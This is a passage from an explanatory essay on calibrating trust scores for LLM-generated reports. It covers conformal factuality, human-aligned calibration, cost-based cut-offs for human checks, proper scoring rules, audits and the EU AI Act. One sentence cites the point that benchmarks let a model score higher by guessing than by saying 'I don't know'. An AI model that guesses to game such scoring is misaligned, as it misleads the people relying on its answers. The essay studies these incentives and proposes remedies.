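An empty report contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that conformal factuality often left little or nothing to read when the factuality target was high. They recommend reporting how many outputs still contain at least one claim and how many still contain enough to answer the question.

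They also deliberately broke the assumption of exchangeability. In one test, they set the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a different model. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, especially on maths problems. In another, they replaced some true claims in new answers with plausible false ones, and that share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the checked cases as well restored the target rate but left many more outputs empty.

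An archive of German reports therefore can't guarantee the manager anything about Poland, and even a mixed archive guarantees only an average. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that easy questions may get more protection than promised and hard ones less. Nine of the 100 archive reports would still contain errors after the deletions. If all nine were about smaller markets, every German report would be error-free, but only 31 of the other 40 (78%) would be. The paper also notes that, without strong assumptions, no method can use limited data to guarantee the exact rate for each individual question.

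Deleting claims one at a time can also leave an argument with a step missing. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims must be coherent as well as factual. For example, if the program deletes a growth rate, it should also delete any sales forecast based on it.

### Fitting the score to its reader

A reader usually has her own opinion about a claim, and even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead her when she combines the two. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person relies more on a claim when its score is higher or when she is more confident of it herself. They prove that in some situations, even with perfectly calibrated scores, nobody who behaves this way can make the best decisions.

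Suppose the manager is sure of claims about bikes and unsure of claims about Poland. Each cell of this table covers 50 claims and shows the share that are right.

| | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| She is unsure | 70% | 60% |
| She is sure | 50% | 100% |

The scores are calibrated, since 60% of claims scored 0.6 are right and 80% of those scored 0.8 are. But among the claims she is unsure about, those scored 0.6 are right more often than those scored 0.8. This could happen if the system gave high scores to Polish figures that many trade articles repeated, and those figures were often out of date. If she should accept a claim only when it has more than a 65% chance of being right, then when she is unsure she should accept claims scored 0.6 and check those scored 0.8, which few people would think of doing.

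Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if a higher score, together with equal or greater confidence from the reader, never means a lower chance that the output is right. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the score separately at each level of the reader's confidence. In the example, the manager would enter how sure she was, and the product would then show 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on the cell.

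*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea in a study with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card picked at random was red or black. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability that it was red, and could change their guess. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the poorly aligned group, the visible cards made red seem rarer when it was more common than the AI's figure implied, and more common when it was rarer.

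Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the well-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But those groups also saw different cards, which makes the comparison less clear. A fairer test used a fourth group, who saw the same misleading cards as the poorly aligned group but got probabilities the researchers had realigned using other players' data. Their rate of best guesses was only about two points higher than the poorly aligned group's. The evidence for that gain was strong for players whose first guess had been best and weak for the others.

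Two points is a small improvement for a product that has to ask each reader how sure she is and collect checked cases for every level of confidence. A company would probably gain more by separating German reports from the rest.

A score might also be used to teach people rather than to inform the decision at hand. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) had beginners practise with an AI that was right about 94% of the time and displayed its probabilities in one of three ways, then tested them without it. The paper concludes that the best-calibrated display is not necessarily the best for learning. That may justify altering the number in a training exercise, where the trainer can explain the change afterwards. A realigned score, by contrast, still matches the real frequencies, and anyone with the records can verify it.

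### Setting the cut-off from costs

Once a score is calibrated, the manager can turn the rule for when a check is worth making into a cut-off. She should skip the check if the chance of being right is above

1 − c / (dL)

where, as before, c is the cost of the check, L the loss from a missed error and d the chance that the check would catch it.

Suppose a wrong growth rate would cost her company €50,000, and a consultant who would certainly catch the mistake charges €500. The cut-off is 1 − 500/50,000, or 99%. If the score is calibrated, a 95 means a 5% chance of error, so the average loss from skipping the check is €2,500. That is five times the consultant's fee, so the check is worth paying for. If the consultant caught only 80% of errors, the cut-off would drop slightly, to 98.75%.

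| Loss from a missed error | Cost of a check that always works | Skip the check above |
|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €500 | 99% |
| €5,000 | €500 | 90% |
| €1,000 | €500 | 50% |
| €500 or less | €500 | Always skip |

The vendor Box suggests accepting scores of 0.90 or more. By the formula, if the scores are calibrated, this makes sense only where a missed error costs no more than ten times as much as a check.

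A company that sets its cut-off from an average can accept outputs it should have checked. Suppose it wants accepted outputs to be 99% accurate, and accepts 900 with a 99.5% chance of being right and 100 with a 95% chance. The average is 99.05%, which meets the target, but with the costs in the first row, the company should still have checked the 100 less reliable outputs.

### Who keeps the scorer honest

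A vendor that earns more from high scores has a reason to inflate them, and the way a customer grades the scores can strengthen that reason. Suppose a vendor believes a report has a 70% chance of being correct. Its customer pays a bonus equal to the score if the report proves correct, and 1 minus the score if it doesn't. The vendor would earn 0.58 on average by printing 0.7, but 0.70 by exaggerating the score to 1.0.

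A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because the scorer gets the best average result by stating what it really believes. The Brier score is one. If the true chance is q and the vendor prints s, the expected Brier score is

(s − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when s equals q. In the example, printing 0.7 gives 0.21 and printing 1.0 gives 0.30, and lower is better.

The expected calibration error doesn't have this property. Scoring every report in the manager's archive 0.70 gets a perfect 0, and so does scoring the German reports 0.95 and the others 0.325. The Brier score is 0.21 for the flat score and 0.12 for the more informative pair.

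A proper scoring rule still works only on the cases that somebody grades, and a vendor can choose easy ones. Customers therefore need a published track record covering every output of a stated kind over a stated period. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method. They also cite Kalai and colleagues' point that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining.

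The company's own record should include checks on a random sample of the high-scoring outputs it would otherwise accept without review. The sample has to be random because staff who choose which outputs to check will tend to pick ones that look odd.

Such audits need to be large when the required accuracy is high. If 60 audited outputs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, the company would need to audit about 300 outputs and find no errors. At €500 each, that would cost €150,000, three times the loss from one missed error. A company that makes a few such decisions a year should check each one. One that processes thousands of similar documents can spread the cost, and any checks it already does on a random selection count towards the total.

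A scorer with no financial tie to the vendor is another safeguard, but the history of bond ratings suggests that changing who pays isn't enough. An independent scorer is more useful if it also keeps its checked cases secret, so that the vendor can't train on them, and publishes how well its scores matched actual results. Even then, the scorer's model may share the vendor's errors, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

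The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires the instructions for such a system to state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias and disregard its output.

Those duties don't extend to the manager's market report. Even where they do apply, a provider could declare a system's average accuracy without showing that its 0.95 on a particular loan file is calibrated. Awareness may not help much either, since in Skitka's simulator, teaching students about these errors reduced only one of the two kinds.

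### Whether to drop the single number

Critics of trust scores can go further and argue that a product shouldn't print a single number for a whole report. The manager's decision depends on three of the 20 claims, and she can't tell from a document-level score whether those three are among the doubtful ones. She can only use the score to trust or distrust the report as a whole.

One argument for keeping a single score is that busy people need a summary. A manager who has to decide by Friday doesn't have time to work through 20 separate scores, each with its own margin of error. Without a summary, she would probably judge the report by its length and tone, which are poor guides to its accuracy. Some software tasks also require a single number. A company with 10,000 invoices has to rank them before its staff start checking, and a single score does this well if correct outputs usually score higher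 than incorrect ones.

Decision-makers do need a summary, but it doesn't have to be a grade. The manager could mark the claims that matter to her and say roughly what a mistake would cost. The product could apply the cost formula to each claim and print "Check two claims before you decide: the date the subsidy ends and the main competitor's price". That is as quick to read as "95" and is about her decision rather than the report in general.

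Such a note could mislead her too, if she took it to mean that the other 18 claims were certainly right. The product would also have to say how often unflagged claims have turned out to be wrong, such as one in 50. That figure can come only from auditing claims that nobody had a reason to doubt.
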